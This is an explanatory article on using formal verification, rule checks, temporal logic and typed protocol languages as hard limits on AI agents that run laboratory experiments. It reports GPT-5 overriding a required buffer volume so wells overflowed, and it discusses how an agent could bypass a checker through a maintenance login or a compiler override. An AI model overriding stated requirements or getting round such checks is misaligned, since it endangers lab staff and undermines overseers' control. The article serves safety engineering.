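# Formal and symbolic checks as hard limits on AI agents that run laboratory experiments

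## AI agents in the laboratory and what a hard boundary is

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. The "Robot Scientist" programme automated this cycle for yeast genomics about two decades ago, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues recount in their survey of the field, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). Around 2023, language models began to take over the choice of experiments. A language model can now read the literature, write a plan, turn the plan into code, and call laboratory equipment as it would any other software tool. A language model that pursues a goal over many steps like this is called an agent.

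The agent is only one component of such a laboratory. In *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) also list planners, optimisers, robot controllers, sensors and safety interlocks. An interlock is a mechanism, often in hardware, that makes an action impossible unless a condition is met. They argue that results should be credited to the whole system unless someone has tested the parts separately. A clean safety record may likewise be due more to the interlocks than to the model.

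An AI agent can propose a step that breaks a machine or overheats a flask, and at night there may be nobody in the room to stop it. Laboratories therefore put a checker between the agent and the equipment. The checker is software that accepts or rejects a single command or a proposed protocol (the ordered steps of an experiment). How far its approval can be trusted depends on the kind of check it performs.

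### One cycle of an experiment

In one of the better-documented examples, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, an automated laboratory that people operate remotely through software. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the machinery of broken-open cells instead of living ones. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much each reaction produced.

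Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the cycle in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed a plate of 384 tiny wells holding four copies each of 78 mixtures, plus controls, and output the design as a structured data file. A validator that the team built with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, then checked the plate layout, the number of copies, the controls, and whether the reagents were available and the volumes allowed. Enough designs failed that the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as it needed. Software converted the accepted files into equipment runs, and robotic arms moved the plates between dispensers, an incubator (usually 20 hours at 30 °C) and a plate reader. The protein yields went back to GPT-5, which interpreted them in a notebook entry and designed the next batch.

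The team ran this loop six times in six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the previous record. People still prepared reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and improved the stock solutions when the measurements were noisy.

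Ginkgo's staff wrote all the code that drove the machines, and GPT-5 could only fill in experimental designs within what Smith and colleagues call a "predefined operational envelope". Their stated reason was to keep the model focused on biology rather than on debugging robot code. The restriction also matters a good deal for safety, because an agent that can specify only reagents and volumes has no way to spin a centrifuge too fast.

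The A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, runs with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, works with powders and furnaces instead. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes a night there. Robots mix and bake the powders, X-ray diffraction shows what they produced, and an AI agent interprets the result and proposes the next round. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the run halts and alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely and look through the cameras. The laboratory iterates roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but its results have been disputed. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported dozens of new materials from the A-Lab and was corrected after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

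More recently, Google's agents have used a framework called VERID to design molecules, run them on a liquid-handling robot and revise the next round from the results, according to a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*. Google describes the system as a research prototype, and its scientists still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot. This was roughly the state of the field in late 2026, with agents completing the experimental cycle without a person choosing each experiment, but with people still overseeing the work.

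### Valid code, wrong bench

Suppose an agent has to warm a beaker of salt water to 60 °C on a hotplate. The hotplate has a temperature probe that should hang in the water, and its controller heats until the probe reads the target. The agent sends `set_temperature(60)`. The command exists, and its argument is a number well inside the hotplate's range.

But an earlier step lifted the probe out to make room for a pipette, and no later step put it back. The probe now measures the air, at 22 °C. The controller heats at full power, the water boils away, and the glass cracks. Every line of code did exactly what the manual promises. The fault is in the state of the bench, which the command does not mention. (*Safe-SDL*, a framework for laboratory safety, has a name for this disconnect: *Safe-SDL* (2026) calls it the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".)

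Two valid designs went wrong in Ginkgo's laboratory, both harmlessly. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of 480 plates, but only after the robots had run them. On one plate, GPT-5 overrode the requirement for 2 microlitres of buffer in every well to fit in more of other reagents, and the wells exceeded their 20-microlitre limit. On the other, its code divided by a million instead of a thousand to convert nanolitres to microlitres. Each well on that plate contained only glucose and ribose and made no protein.

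Two errors in 480 is a good rate when an error only wastes a plate. The team later added a rule that prevents the buffer error from recurring. Learning rules from accidents like this is sensible for a protein screen but a poor way to run a furnace, because a furnace accident can do much more harm.

### How far a model's own judgement goes

If models reliably noticed the misplaced probe, a separate checker would matter much less. The best-known benchmark relevant to this is probably LabSafety Bench. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of hazard identification, risk assessment and the prediction of consequences, using multiple-choice questions and open-ended scenarios. The published LabSafety Bench scores come from models that have since been replaced, so they are weak evidence about the models a laboratory could deploy in late 2026. Two benchmarks from autumn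 2026 are more useful for that, though neither reruns LabSafety Bench and their scores are not comparable with it.

*BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,000 questions about photographs and videos from real chemistry laboratories. Chemists and robotics experts wrote the questions by hand. Sixty of them concern safety and good practice. For these, the model looks at a picture of a bench and picks an answer from a list. Three chemists who had not helped build the benchmark averaged 95.0% on these sixty questions. Random guessing on the image questions gives about 30%.

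| Who answered | Safety and good-practice questions, % correct |
|---|---|
| Human chemists | 95.0 |
| ACE-Brain-0-8B (small model for robots) | 76.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3 |

The mean over all 28 models is about 41%. Oddly, GPT-5.5 scored much lower than GPT-5.4, and Kimi-K2.6 much lower than Kimi-K2.5. With only sixty questions, luck can move a score by a dozen points either way, so the ranking deserves little weight. Every model trails the chemists by more than that. The test cannot show whether a wrong answer comes from missing knowledge or from misreading the picture. A model may have learned that the probe belongs in the water but fail to detect, in a cluttered photograph, that it is hanging outside. An agent that reads sensor values instead of pictures would not have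 that problem.

LabOPBench comes closer to the decisions an agent has to make. Li and colleagues collected 756 questions from organic synthesis and materials science, each with some evidence (a photograph, a spectrum, an instrument's screen) and enough context to decide what is happening or what to do next. Eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the free-text answers against scoring guides that experts wrote. Both were also among the models tested, but this is less of a problem than it seems, because when two experts regraded a sample of Claude's answers, the category averages moved by less than 1.5 points.

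On a subset of 100 questions, five undergraduates averaged 31.0%, five PhD participants averaged 45.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7, the best model, scored 43.7%. Models need external limits for the same reason that laboratories have fuses and interlocks, which is that even trained people make mistakes. The PhD participants lost more than half the marks, and the best model did almost as well as they did, so this is a better argument for limits than saying that models are worse than trained people. Newer models will probably score higher, but judgement that is right most of the time can't serve as a hard limit, whether it comes from a person or a model.

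### Three tests for a hard boundary

A hard boundary is a limit on an agent's actions, enforced by fixed rules that run outside the agent and apply to every action. The agent cannot switch it off or get around it by arguing. A safeguard qualifies as a hard boundary if it passes three tests.

- **The rule is fixed and outside the model.** The same command in the same laboratory state gets the same verdict, whatever justification the agent attaches to it.
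- **Every action passes through it.** If the agent can also reach the hotplate through a maintenance login, the checker guards one door of two.
- **It fails closed.** When a sensor goes silent, the checker crashes or a command is of an unknown type, the action does not happen.

A checker that fails closed also produces false rejections, blocking some actions that are safe. A loose cable can idle a laboratory all night, which makes it tempting to relax the rule the next morning.

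A safety prompt is an instruction in the model's input, such as "never heat an unattended flask". It is not a hard boundary, because the rest of the input also affects what the model does, and nothing outside the model enforces the instruction.

Unlike a prompt, refusal training changes the model itself, but it still produces only a tendency to decline certain requests. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) measured how 13 models from six providers respond to requests involving benign, controlled and designer-drug molecules. Their safety behaviour varied with the model and the kind of target, as one might expect, but also with the notation for the molecule and the model's reasoning-effort setting. A rule table can also depend on notation, but an engineer can remove that dependence by converting every notation to a single form before applying the rule. Refusal training also targets harmful requests, and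 a request for warm salt water is not harmful.

A second model acting as judge is harder to classify. It sits outside the agent, and a laboratory can route every action through it and block any action it doesn't approve. But it doesn't apply a fixed rule, and its verdict can change with wording, including how the agent words its plan. Ding and colleagues place a model's opinion in the bottom band of their ranking of verification signals and formal proof checkers at the top. They cite work on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, which found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones, though GPT-4 is now a very old model. In the Ginkgo experiments, a second model acting as principal investigator scored GPT-5's designs during the first three rounds, and the best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. That judge rated scientific promise, not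 danger, so the evidence is indirect. A judge is still worth having in addition to a boundary because it may well catch a problem for which nobody wrote a rule.

The Pydantic checker at Ginkgo does fairly well on all three tests. People wrote its rules, the team ran only designs that had passed it, and a design that failed stayed out of the laboratory. From the fourth round on, GPT-5 had access to the checker's code, which does no harm as long as the model cannot edit the copy that makes the decision. Two bad plates still went through, which is possible because "hard" describes how strictly a rule applies, not whether it is the right rule.

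### What each kind of check covers

All of these methods need a specification, which is an exact statement of what must always or never happen. For the beaker, the specification could require the heater to be off whenever the probe is out of the water.

Formal verification proves that every behaviour of a mathematical model of the system meets the specification, including behaviours that nobody has tested. The model here is a description of the laboratory, not a language model, and the proof holds for the real laboratory only if that description is accurate. For example, if the description assumes that a probe always reads correctly, the proof no longer guarantees that the laboratory meets the specification once the probe breaks.

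Model checking is an automatic way to get such a proof. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the steps between them, and a program explores every state that the system can reach. The beaker has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, because the heater is on or off, the probe is in or out, and the water is present or gone. The program finds the sequence "lift probe, switch on heater" and prints it as a counterexample. If it found no bad state, it would have proved that the system as described can never reach one. Larger systems are harder to check because each extra on-off item doubles the number of states, and thirty items make over a billion.

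SMT solvers (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") are programs that search for values that make a formula true. To prove that something never happens, an engineer gives the solver a formula for it happening and hopes that the search comes up empty. Ginkgo's overfull wells make a good exercise, though what follows is a reconstruction and not the team's own code. Each well receives 2 microlitres of DNA solution and 5 of cell extract. Let *b* be the buffer volume in the design file and *v* the volume of everything else. Suppose the checker requires

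*b* + *v* + 7 ≤ 20.

The dispenser, however, adds 2 microlitres of buffer whatever the file contains, so the true volume is *v* + 9. A solver searching for a design that passes the checker but has *v* + 9 > 20 would return something like *b* = 0, *v* = 13, for which the file adds up to 20 but the well holds 22. If the rule *b* = 2 is added, *v* can be at most 11 and the true volume at most 20, so no counterexample exists. This result holds for every possible volume, including untested ones, but only if someone has written the dispenser's fixed 2 microlitres into the formula. A solver sometimes runs out of time without an answer, and a checker that fails closed then rejects the design.

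A type check confirms that each value in a program is of the right kind. If nanolitres and microlitres are separate types, and a library converts between them, the programmer never writes the conversion factor and so can't get it wrong. A type check that runs before the program starts covers every possible run, but it checks only the kind of value, so it would accept 600 °C where 60 °C was intended.

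Rule checks test explicit conditions on one protocol or command, such as whether the target temperature is below 80 °C, the reagent is in stock, or the well has room. They prove nothing about other commands, but a checker that every command must pass through can test each one as it comes. Their main weakness is that they miss problems nobody thought to write a rule for. Ginkgo's checker combined type and rule checks on one data file at a time, and it checked files before they reached real equipment.

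Simulation runs the protocol on a software model of the equipment, and covers only the cases tried. VERID uses a digital twin, a simulation that is kept synchronized with the real equipment. The twin tracks the position of the robot's arm, the liquid in each well and the remaining pipette tips. Before any command is sent, the system checks for collisions, tips that would draw up air, and mismatched containers. A simulation will not reveal a hazard it does not model, however many times it is run. For example, a simulator that tracks only volumes and positions will not show that a reaction gives off heat.

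### Where a check can sit

The earliest point for a check is the proposal, when there is only a goal or a request, such as warming some salt water to 60 °C. A check at this point can settle whether anyone should run the experiment at all, but it has no information about the bench.

A static check, which runs before the experiment starts, can compare the ordered steps of the protocol. It can detect that step 4 lifts the probe, step 6 switches on the heater, and no step in between puts the probe back. The fault is easiest to fix at this stage because no water is hot yet. The check works only if the protocol records every movement of the probe, so it won't help if a student later moves the probe by hand.

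Checking each command individually covers the case of the student. Just before the heater turns on, the checker tests a precondition, which is something that must be true before the action is allowed. Here, the precondition is that the probe is in liquid at that moment. Testing it requires a sensor or a digital twin that reflects the current state of the bench.

A runtime monitor follows the measurements and can stop the process. For example, if the heater has been at full power for ten minutes and the probe still reads 22 °C, the monitor should cut the heat, even if every earlier check passed.

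The last layer is the hardware. A thermal fuse inside the hotplate breaks the circuit at a set temperature, even when all the software above it is wrong. This protects the hotplate, but the sample may still be ruined because the fuse cuts the power whatever the stage of the experiment.

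## Turning laboratory safety rules into conditions a machine can check

The specification for the beaker was a single condition, that the heater must be off whenever the probe is out of the water. A real laboratory has hundreds of such conditions. Most are written only for human readers, and some are known to staff but not written down. Someone has to put them in a form that software can test, and if they make a mistake, the checker will enforce the wrong rule. It may then find no violation in an unsafe plan, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), calls false assurance.

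### Where the rules come from

Equipment limits are the easiest rules to convert because they are already numbers. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) lists the limits that VERID, the framework with the digital twin, checks before it runs anything. They include the volume of each container, the clearances around moving parts and the maximum speed for shaking. VERID also has a table of chemicals that must not come into contact.

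Hazard statements are short standard phrases about fire, exposure, storage and protective equipment. PubChem, a public database of chemicals, has them for many substances, but they are written for people who can work out what "keep away from heat" means on a particular bench. Safety manuals describe whole procedures and take even more common sense to apply.

Staff knowledge is the hardest to collect. VERID lets scientists inspect a step that went wrong and add a structured note about it to the archive used to train the agents. These notes should improve the agents, but they do not tighten the limits on what the agents can do until someone also turns them into rules.

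### From a sentence to a monitor

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for laboratory robots that automatically converts safety rules into conditions a machine can check. One example is a rule about hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." The acid gives off chlorine gas when it meets sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. A language model turns the rule into a record with six fields.

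| Field | Content for the bleach rule |
|---|---|
| Constraint type | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Predicate (the condition to test) | The destination container must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

The sentence names only one of the two chemicals, so the model has to infer the acid from the context. It also has to infer that a robot can mix two liquids by pouring one into the other, since the sentence doesn't mention pouring.

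A compiler, which contains no language model, then builds a monitor from the record. The constraint type selects a check function that the team wrote in advance, the substances and the predicate supply its settings, and the list of actions determines when it runs. At each step of an experiment, the robot's controller proposes an action. LabGuard evaluates the monitors that cover this action against the current contents, volume and temperature of the containers, then allows, modifies or blocks the action. For example, it prevents the robot from pouring acid into a flask that holds bleach.

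The system checks one action at a time against its rules, and the incompatibility check looks up the two substances in a table without simulating any chemistry. But no language model runs during the experiment, so the rules are fixed and outside the model, as a hard boundary requires.

The compiler rejects a record if a field is missing, if it doesn't recognise a substance or if no check function exists for the predicate. Rejecting a record can make the system fail open, because a rejected record produces no monitor and the actions it should have restricted go ahead unless somebody notices and repairs the record.

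### How well LabGuard's translations work

The team collected 203 rules: 71 from safety manuals, 62 from PubChem's hazard statements, 20 from chemical safety references, and 50 that experts wrote for robot controllers. Paraphrasing turned these into 812 examples, and five people with backgrounds in chemistry or robotics reviewed them all. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the examples and added fixed text patterns to recognise the names of substances.

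The most demanding test left out all the rules from one source during training, then had the model translate them. The model scored an F1 of 79.4 out of 100 for identifying the actions each rule covers. F1 drops when the model lists actions the rule does not cover or omits actions it does. The model's predicate exactly matched the reviewed version only 23.1% of the time. When the resulting monitors ran in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory, 23.8% of episodes contained an unsafe event, and the rate of false interventions was 6.2%.

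The 39.5% that the abstract compares with 23.8% is the rate with monitors that the same model produced before fine-tuning, not the rate without any monitors. Monitors made from simple text patterns had a lower rate than that, 34.2%. The safety layer logged these events itself, so all of the figures may omit hazards that it has no monitor for.

Two other experiments include a comparison without monitors. In one, the team replayed 100 scripted scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe.

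| Where the monitors came from | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No monitors | 7 | 1 |
| Text patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned model | 41 | 7 |
| Records that people had reviewed | 54 | 4 |

The fine-tuned model's monitors missed 29 unsafe scenarios. Sixteen needed a kind of check that nobody had written, such as one that tracks the heat from a reaction, and the reviewed records missed them too. The monitors missed the other 13 because of translation errors.

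The quality of the predicates hardly affected how many unsafe scenarios the system caught. When the team left a source out of training, a loose measure of predicate accuracy fell from 87.5 to 20.4, but the share of unsafe scenarios caught fell only from 58.6% to 58.2%. Yang and colleagues explain that once the system knows when a rule applies, the human-written check functions and table of substances supply most of what else is needed. The model mainly has to pick the right function at the right moment, which is a much smaller task than writing a safety condition from scratch.

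In the other experiment, a simulated robot with poor pouring skills committed 2.8 violations per episode without monitors and 0.6 with the full system. A filter that keeps the robot's joints and speeds within fixed bounds alone reduced the figure to 0.9, and it did not have to be translated from a written sentence. All of these tests took place in simulation.

### Rules about order, and one rule with two meanings

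LabGuard's model fills in a form, and the form allows 15 types of constraint. For rules about order and timing that don't fit such a form, researchers mostly use temporal logic. Linear temporal logic treats a run as a sequence of states and adds a few words about time to ordinary conditions:

- *always p* means that *p* holds in every state from now on;
- *eventually p* means that *p* holds in at least one of them;
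- *p until q* means that *q* happens at some point and *p* holds up to then.

Signal temporal logic adds measured values and clock times, so it can express "below 80 °C for the next ten minutes". Model checkers and runtime monitors can use these formulas.

Suppose the beaker rule in the manual reads, "Do not switch on the heater until the probe is in the water." There are at least two reasonable ways to formalise it.

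1. (heater off) until (probe in water)
2. always (if heater on, then probe in water)

In the accident from the previous section, the probe was out of the water when the heater came on. Formula 1 still holds for this run, because the probe was in the water at the beginning, which satisfies the "until", and the formula restricts nothing after that. Formula 2 fails. The formulas also give different results for a day when the probe stays in its drawer and nobody heats anything. Formula 2 holds, but formula 1 fails because "until" requires the probe to go in eventually.

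A chemist would hardly notice the ambiguity, knowing what the probe is for, but a translation system has only the sentence and whatever it can infer. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that a system translating confidential aerospace requirements failed most often when a requirement left out the timing and the model defaulted to a loose "eventually".

Newer models are good enough to be useful here. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 15 requirements from real software documents. They concluded that such models are becoming viable assistants in a partly manual process. Tellingly, they used their own handwritten formulas only as a guide when grading, because many of the sentences had more than one correct translation. (A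 much gloomier figure, 24.8% of translations correct, also appears in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, but it concerns GPT-4o and a language for describing planning problems, not temporal logic.)

A stronger model will guess better, but it can't recover information that the sentence doesn't contain. It could ask the user instead. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that questions the user before translating a requirement. It checks for vagueness, where a value is missing ("keep the solution warm"), and for ambiguity, where the sentence has several plausible meanings. In one example, a user wants signal *x*₂ to decrease "for the next 30 seconds" if signal *x*₁ exceeds 0.2 at some time between 10 and 150 seconds. The system asks how far *x*₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin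 the first time *x*₁ exceeds 0.2. Human evaluators judged that the system had clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements.

The formula at the end of that example is still wrong, however. It reads

F[10, 150] (*x*₁ > 0.2) → G[0, 30] (*x*₂ < 0.5),

where F stands for "eventually", G for "always", the arrow for "if … then", and the brackets contain times in seconds. The 30-second window in this formula begins at time zero, not when *x*₁ crosses 0.2. And "decrease by 0.5" has become "stay below 0.5". Specialists in the subject wrote the paper, so such mismatches must be easy to miss.

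Software can catch some of them. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses fixed rules to derive the admissible readings of a sentence, and certifies a model's formula only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. It uses no language model to reach the verdict, and it can abstain. It works with first-order logic, which has no built-in operators for time, but a version for temporal logic might well reject the formula above. That version would presumably accept both heater formulas, since both are admissible readings, so the laboratory would still have to choose between them.

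### A statistical guarantee for translation

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user pick a success rate, such as 99%, and guarantees under certain conditions that a translation will be correct with at least that probability.

The system builds a formula one piece at a time. Each piece is either an operator, such as "until", or a condition, such as "the robot is in kitchen 2". The system asks a language model for each piece ten times and counts how often each answer comes up. These counts need calibration because an answer that comes up seven times out of ten may not be right 70% of the time. The team took 200 sentences with known formulas and noted, for each sentence, the lowest frequency that any correct piece received from either of two models. For a 99% target, the cut-off is the second-lowest of these 200 frequencies, so that at least 199 of them reach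 it.

For a new sentence, the system keeps every answer that reaches the cut-off. If only one is left, the system puts it into the formula. If several are left, the second model answers the same question, and the system keeps only the answers both models agree on. If there is still more than one, the user chooses.

At the 99% setting, 99.24% of the translations were correct, and only 4% of the sentences needed help from the user. Without calibration, always taking the first model's most frequent answer was correct for 87.4% of a separate sample. The two models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, so current models would probably be more accurate even without calibration.

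The guarantee covers sentences from the same source as the calibration set, and it assumes that the user picks the right answer whenever it is offered. The team calibrated on delivery tasks for a mobile robot. When they switched to tasks involving messages, conversations with people and exploration, success at the 99% setting fell to 84.5%. A laboratory that calibrates on pipetting rules and then translates furnace rules should expect some drop too.

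"Correct" also means correct according to whoever wrote the calibration formulas. One test sentence tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while" it delivers a pass. Sundarsingh and colleagues note that this sentence can be translated into two formulas with different meanings, and they counted the one they had intended as correct. The guarantee would still hold even though someone who had the other meaning in mind would get the wrong formula.

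Finally, 99% is an average over sentences. A laboratory that translated 203 rules, the number in LabGuard's collection, should expect about two wrong formulas and could not tell from the guarantee which ones they were.

### Can people catch the model's mistakes?

Even though a model writes the rules, they can still serve as a hard boundary outside the model. Each formal rule is short, so people can review it once, and the checker then applies it unchanged to every action. A mistake in a rule also stays the same from day to day, so once somebody finds it, they can fix it for good, whereas a model that judges each action afresh can always go wrong in a new way.

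I think the reply is right in principle, but it depends on how good people are at reviewing.

LabGuard's replay test provides some support from a laboratory setting. The records that people had reviewed caught 13 more unsafe scenarios than the model's own translations, with fewer false alarms. However, the review was fairly easy, because there were five reviewers and each record had the same few labelled fields.

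Temporal logic is harder to review. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a specification would guarantee that a robot team wins a simple game of capture the flag. They could answer that it would, that it left room for a loss, or that no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time. They also tended to approve specifications, and were wrong more often than right about those that left room for a loss, which are the ones a safety review is meant to catch. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants familiar with formal methods did slightly better but were particularly prone to overconfidence.

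Working out everything a specification allows in a game is harder than comparing one formula with one sentence. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested something closer to that comparison. Researchers who already knew temporal logic made mistakes in 15% of their answers when translating formulas into English, and in 28% when translating English into formulas. For students, the figures were about 23% and 47%. Reading formulas is therefore easier than writing them, which is a good reason to let a model write the draft and have a person check it.

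But 15% is a high error rate for a safety review. When writing formulas, the researchers most often erred by leaving out an "always", and when reading them, they often assumed one that wasn't there. Without its "always", formula 2 for the heater applies only to the first instant of the run, and a reviewer who assumes the word is there will approve the faulty formula.

Better tools might improve reviews more than better reviewers would. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a tool that computes which requests a cloud system's access rules allow and summarises them in readable form. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest sub-task from 39% to 93%. The study did not cover laboratory rules, but the idea should carry over. A program could compare the two heater formulas, find the run in which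 someone lifts the probe out, and ask a chemist whether the laboratory should allow it, which the chemist could answer without knowing formal logic.

Having a model do the review is cheaper but less reliable. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that numbers every requirement to expose omissions and translates each formal rule back into plain language to compare it with the original. The pipeline also compares the rules' verdicts with those of a language model acting as judge. The judge and the translator are the same underlying model, so if it misreads a requirement in the same way both times, the verdicts will agree and the comparison won't reveal the error.

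Even a perfect review can become outdated when the laboratory changes. For example, the bleach rule lists the commands for pouring, transferring and mixing. If the laboratory buys a dispenser whose command is called "dispense", the rule won't apply to that machine until someone adds the command to the list.

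## Checking a protocol as a program before it runs

The bleach rule would not cover the new dispenser because that machine has its own name for adding liquid. A protocol language avoids this by having a fixed list of actions. A step is written as "add", a compiler translates it into the command each machine uses, and a rule about "add" covers every machine the compiler supports. The compiler also checks the whole protocol before anything moves, and it can reject the protocol if it contains an error.

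### What a compiler can reject

In an invented language, the salt-water experiment might look like this:

```
beaker = container of 250 mL
add 200 mL of water to beaker
add 2 g of salt to beaker
heat beaker to 60 °C for 10 min on hotplate
```

Every item has a type. The beaker is a container with a capacity, water and salt are materials, 200 mL is a volume, and the hotplate is a device with a range of settings. Given a list of the reagents in stock and the limits of the hotplate, the compiler can reject lines such as these:

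| Faulty line | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|
| `add 2 g of sugar to beaker` | Sugar is not on the list of reagents |
| `heat beaker to 60 mL` | Millilitres do not measure temperature |
| a second `add 200 mL of water to beaker` | The total of 400 mL exceeds the beaker's 250 mL |
| `heat beaker to 600 °C on hotplate` | The hotplate does not go that high |

People often call a protocol that passes such checks "verified", but the word can mean at least three things. It can mean that the protocol is well formed, so every action exists in the language and has the details it needs. It can mean that the protocol is executable on this equipment, so the machines in the room can carry out each step with these containers and settings. It can also mean that the protocol is chemically safe, so no step produces a toxic gas or an explosion. A protocol can be well formed and executable but still unsafe,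 for example if it mixes acid with bleach, and a harmless protocol can fail both of the other checks.

### BioScript's check on mixing

*BioScript* (Ott, Loveless and colleagues, 2018) describes a language for programming microfluidic chips, which move droplets around a grid of electrodes and can merge, split and heat them. The language's compiler checks programs for one kind of chemical danger, the mixing of substances that react badly together.

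The types come from the US Environmental Protection Agency and National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which have sorted 9,800 chemicals into 68 reactivity groups. A chemical can belong to several groups (about three on average in BioScript's tests), so its type is a set of groups.

Ott and colleagues computed a table in advance with a cell for every pair of groups. To fill a cell, their software pairs every chemical in one group with every chemical in the other. If the agencies rate any of these pairs "Incompatible", the cell counts as hazardous. Otherwise the cell lists the groups that the products could belong to, plus the two original groups, because some starting material usually remains after a reaction.

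Suppose the program contains `x = mix a with b for 10s`. The compiler accepts this line only if *a* and *b* are both still available and no group of *a* has a hazardous cell with any group of *b*. If *T*(*i*, *j*) is the content of the cell for groups *i* and *j*, the type of *x* must satisfy

type(*x*) ⊇ *T*(*i*, *j*) for every group *i* of *a* and every group *j* of *b*.

The compiler then removes *a* and *b* from the list of available materials, because the liquid is now in *x*.

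Here is a kitchen example with a made-up table. Vinegar has the type {acid}, baking-soda solution {base}, and both water and cabbage juice {water}.

```
1  d = mix vinegar with water for 10s
2  e = mix d with soda for 10s
3  f = mix d with cabbage_juice for 10s
```

In line 1, the cell for acid and water is safe and contains {acid, water}, which becomes the type of *d*. In line 2, the compiler looks up two cells. Acid with base gives {acid, base, salt, water}, and water with base gives {water, base}, so *e* gets the type {acid, base, salt, water}. Line 3 fails because *d* no longer exists. The programmer probably meant *e*, or should have split *d* into two droplets first.

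If line 3 added bleach to *e* instead, the compiler would reject that too, because *e* still counts as an acid. The rejection is correct if the soda left some of the vinegar unneutralised. If there was enough soda to neutralise all the vinegar, the hazard from the acid is gone, but the compiler would still reject the step because the types contain no amounts.

### What the proof covers

Ott and colleagues described mathematically how a program runs. In their description, a program gets stuck if it reaches an unsafe mix or tries to use a droplet that no longer exists. They then proved that a program that passes the type check can always take its next step unless it has finished, and that what remains after that step still passes the check. An accepted program therefore never reaches an unsafe mix, whichever branches it takes and however many times its loops run. They also proved that the compiler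 can work out the types whenever valid types exist, so a biologist doesn't have to write them. The compiler uses an SMT solver for this search, which took about 1.6 seconds on average.

This is formal verification, and it supports the claim of chemical safety as long as the table marks every dangerous combination as hazardous. The types don't include temperature or concentration, so they miss mixtures that are stable at 20 °C but dangerous at 100 °C.

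In practical tests, the compiler rejected all five programs based on documented accidents, such as mixing nitric acid with methanol, and accepted all 14 assays that Ott and colleagues considered safe, including a glucose test. Nineteen chosen programs are not enough to estimate how often the check would be wrong in daily use, but one of the paper's examples suggests that false rejections could be common. The compiler rejects a synthesis of paracetamol on the grounds that water and acetonitrile produce hydrogen cyanide, yet chemists routinely mix the two as a solvent for chromatography.

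A user can override a false rejection. In a shorter, later paper of the same name, Ott, Loveless and colleagues say that the compiler shows its warnings but lets the programmer finish compiling and run the program. This is sensible for a chemist who needs a hazardous reaction. But if the programmer is an AI agent, the check is a hard limit only if the laboratory reserves the override for people.

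BioScript does not check volumes either, and one of its programs shows why checking them is harder than in the beaker example. The program copies DNA by heating and cooling a droplet 50 times, and it adds 50 microlitres whenever evaporation has shrunk the droplet to 50 microlitres or less. A compiler that added up every possible refill would count 2,500 microlitres and reject the program. If it also accounted for the condition, it would find that a refill never brings the droplet above 100 microlitres, as long as the sensor is accurate.

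### XDL and the retry loop

Other protocol languages target larger equipment. Antha and Autoprotocol describe experiments for cloud laboratories, and LabOP and BPL describe biological protocols in a form that different machines can share. XDL, the Chemical Description Language, is used for chemistry. Its files list the hardware and reagents, then the steps in order, for example `<Add vessel="V1" reagent="water" volume="10 mL"/>`.

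The language models of the time had been trained on very little XDL and could not write it unaided. *Errors are Useful Prompts* (Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with CLAIRify, a system that gives the model a description of XDL along with the experiment in plain English. The model writes a plan in XDL, and a verifier with fixed rules checks whether the plan has the right structure, whether each action exists and has its required properties, and whether the plan uses only the listed hardware and reagents. If the verifier finds errors, it returns the plan with a list of them and the model tries again, up to ten times.

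The feedback has to be specific. In a trial with ten procedures, the model never produced a valid plan when the only feedback was that its last plan was wrong. It succeeded on 30% of the procedures when it received the list of errors without the plan, and on all ten when it received both.

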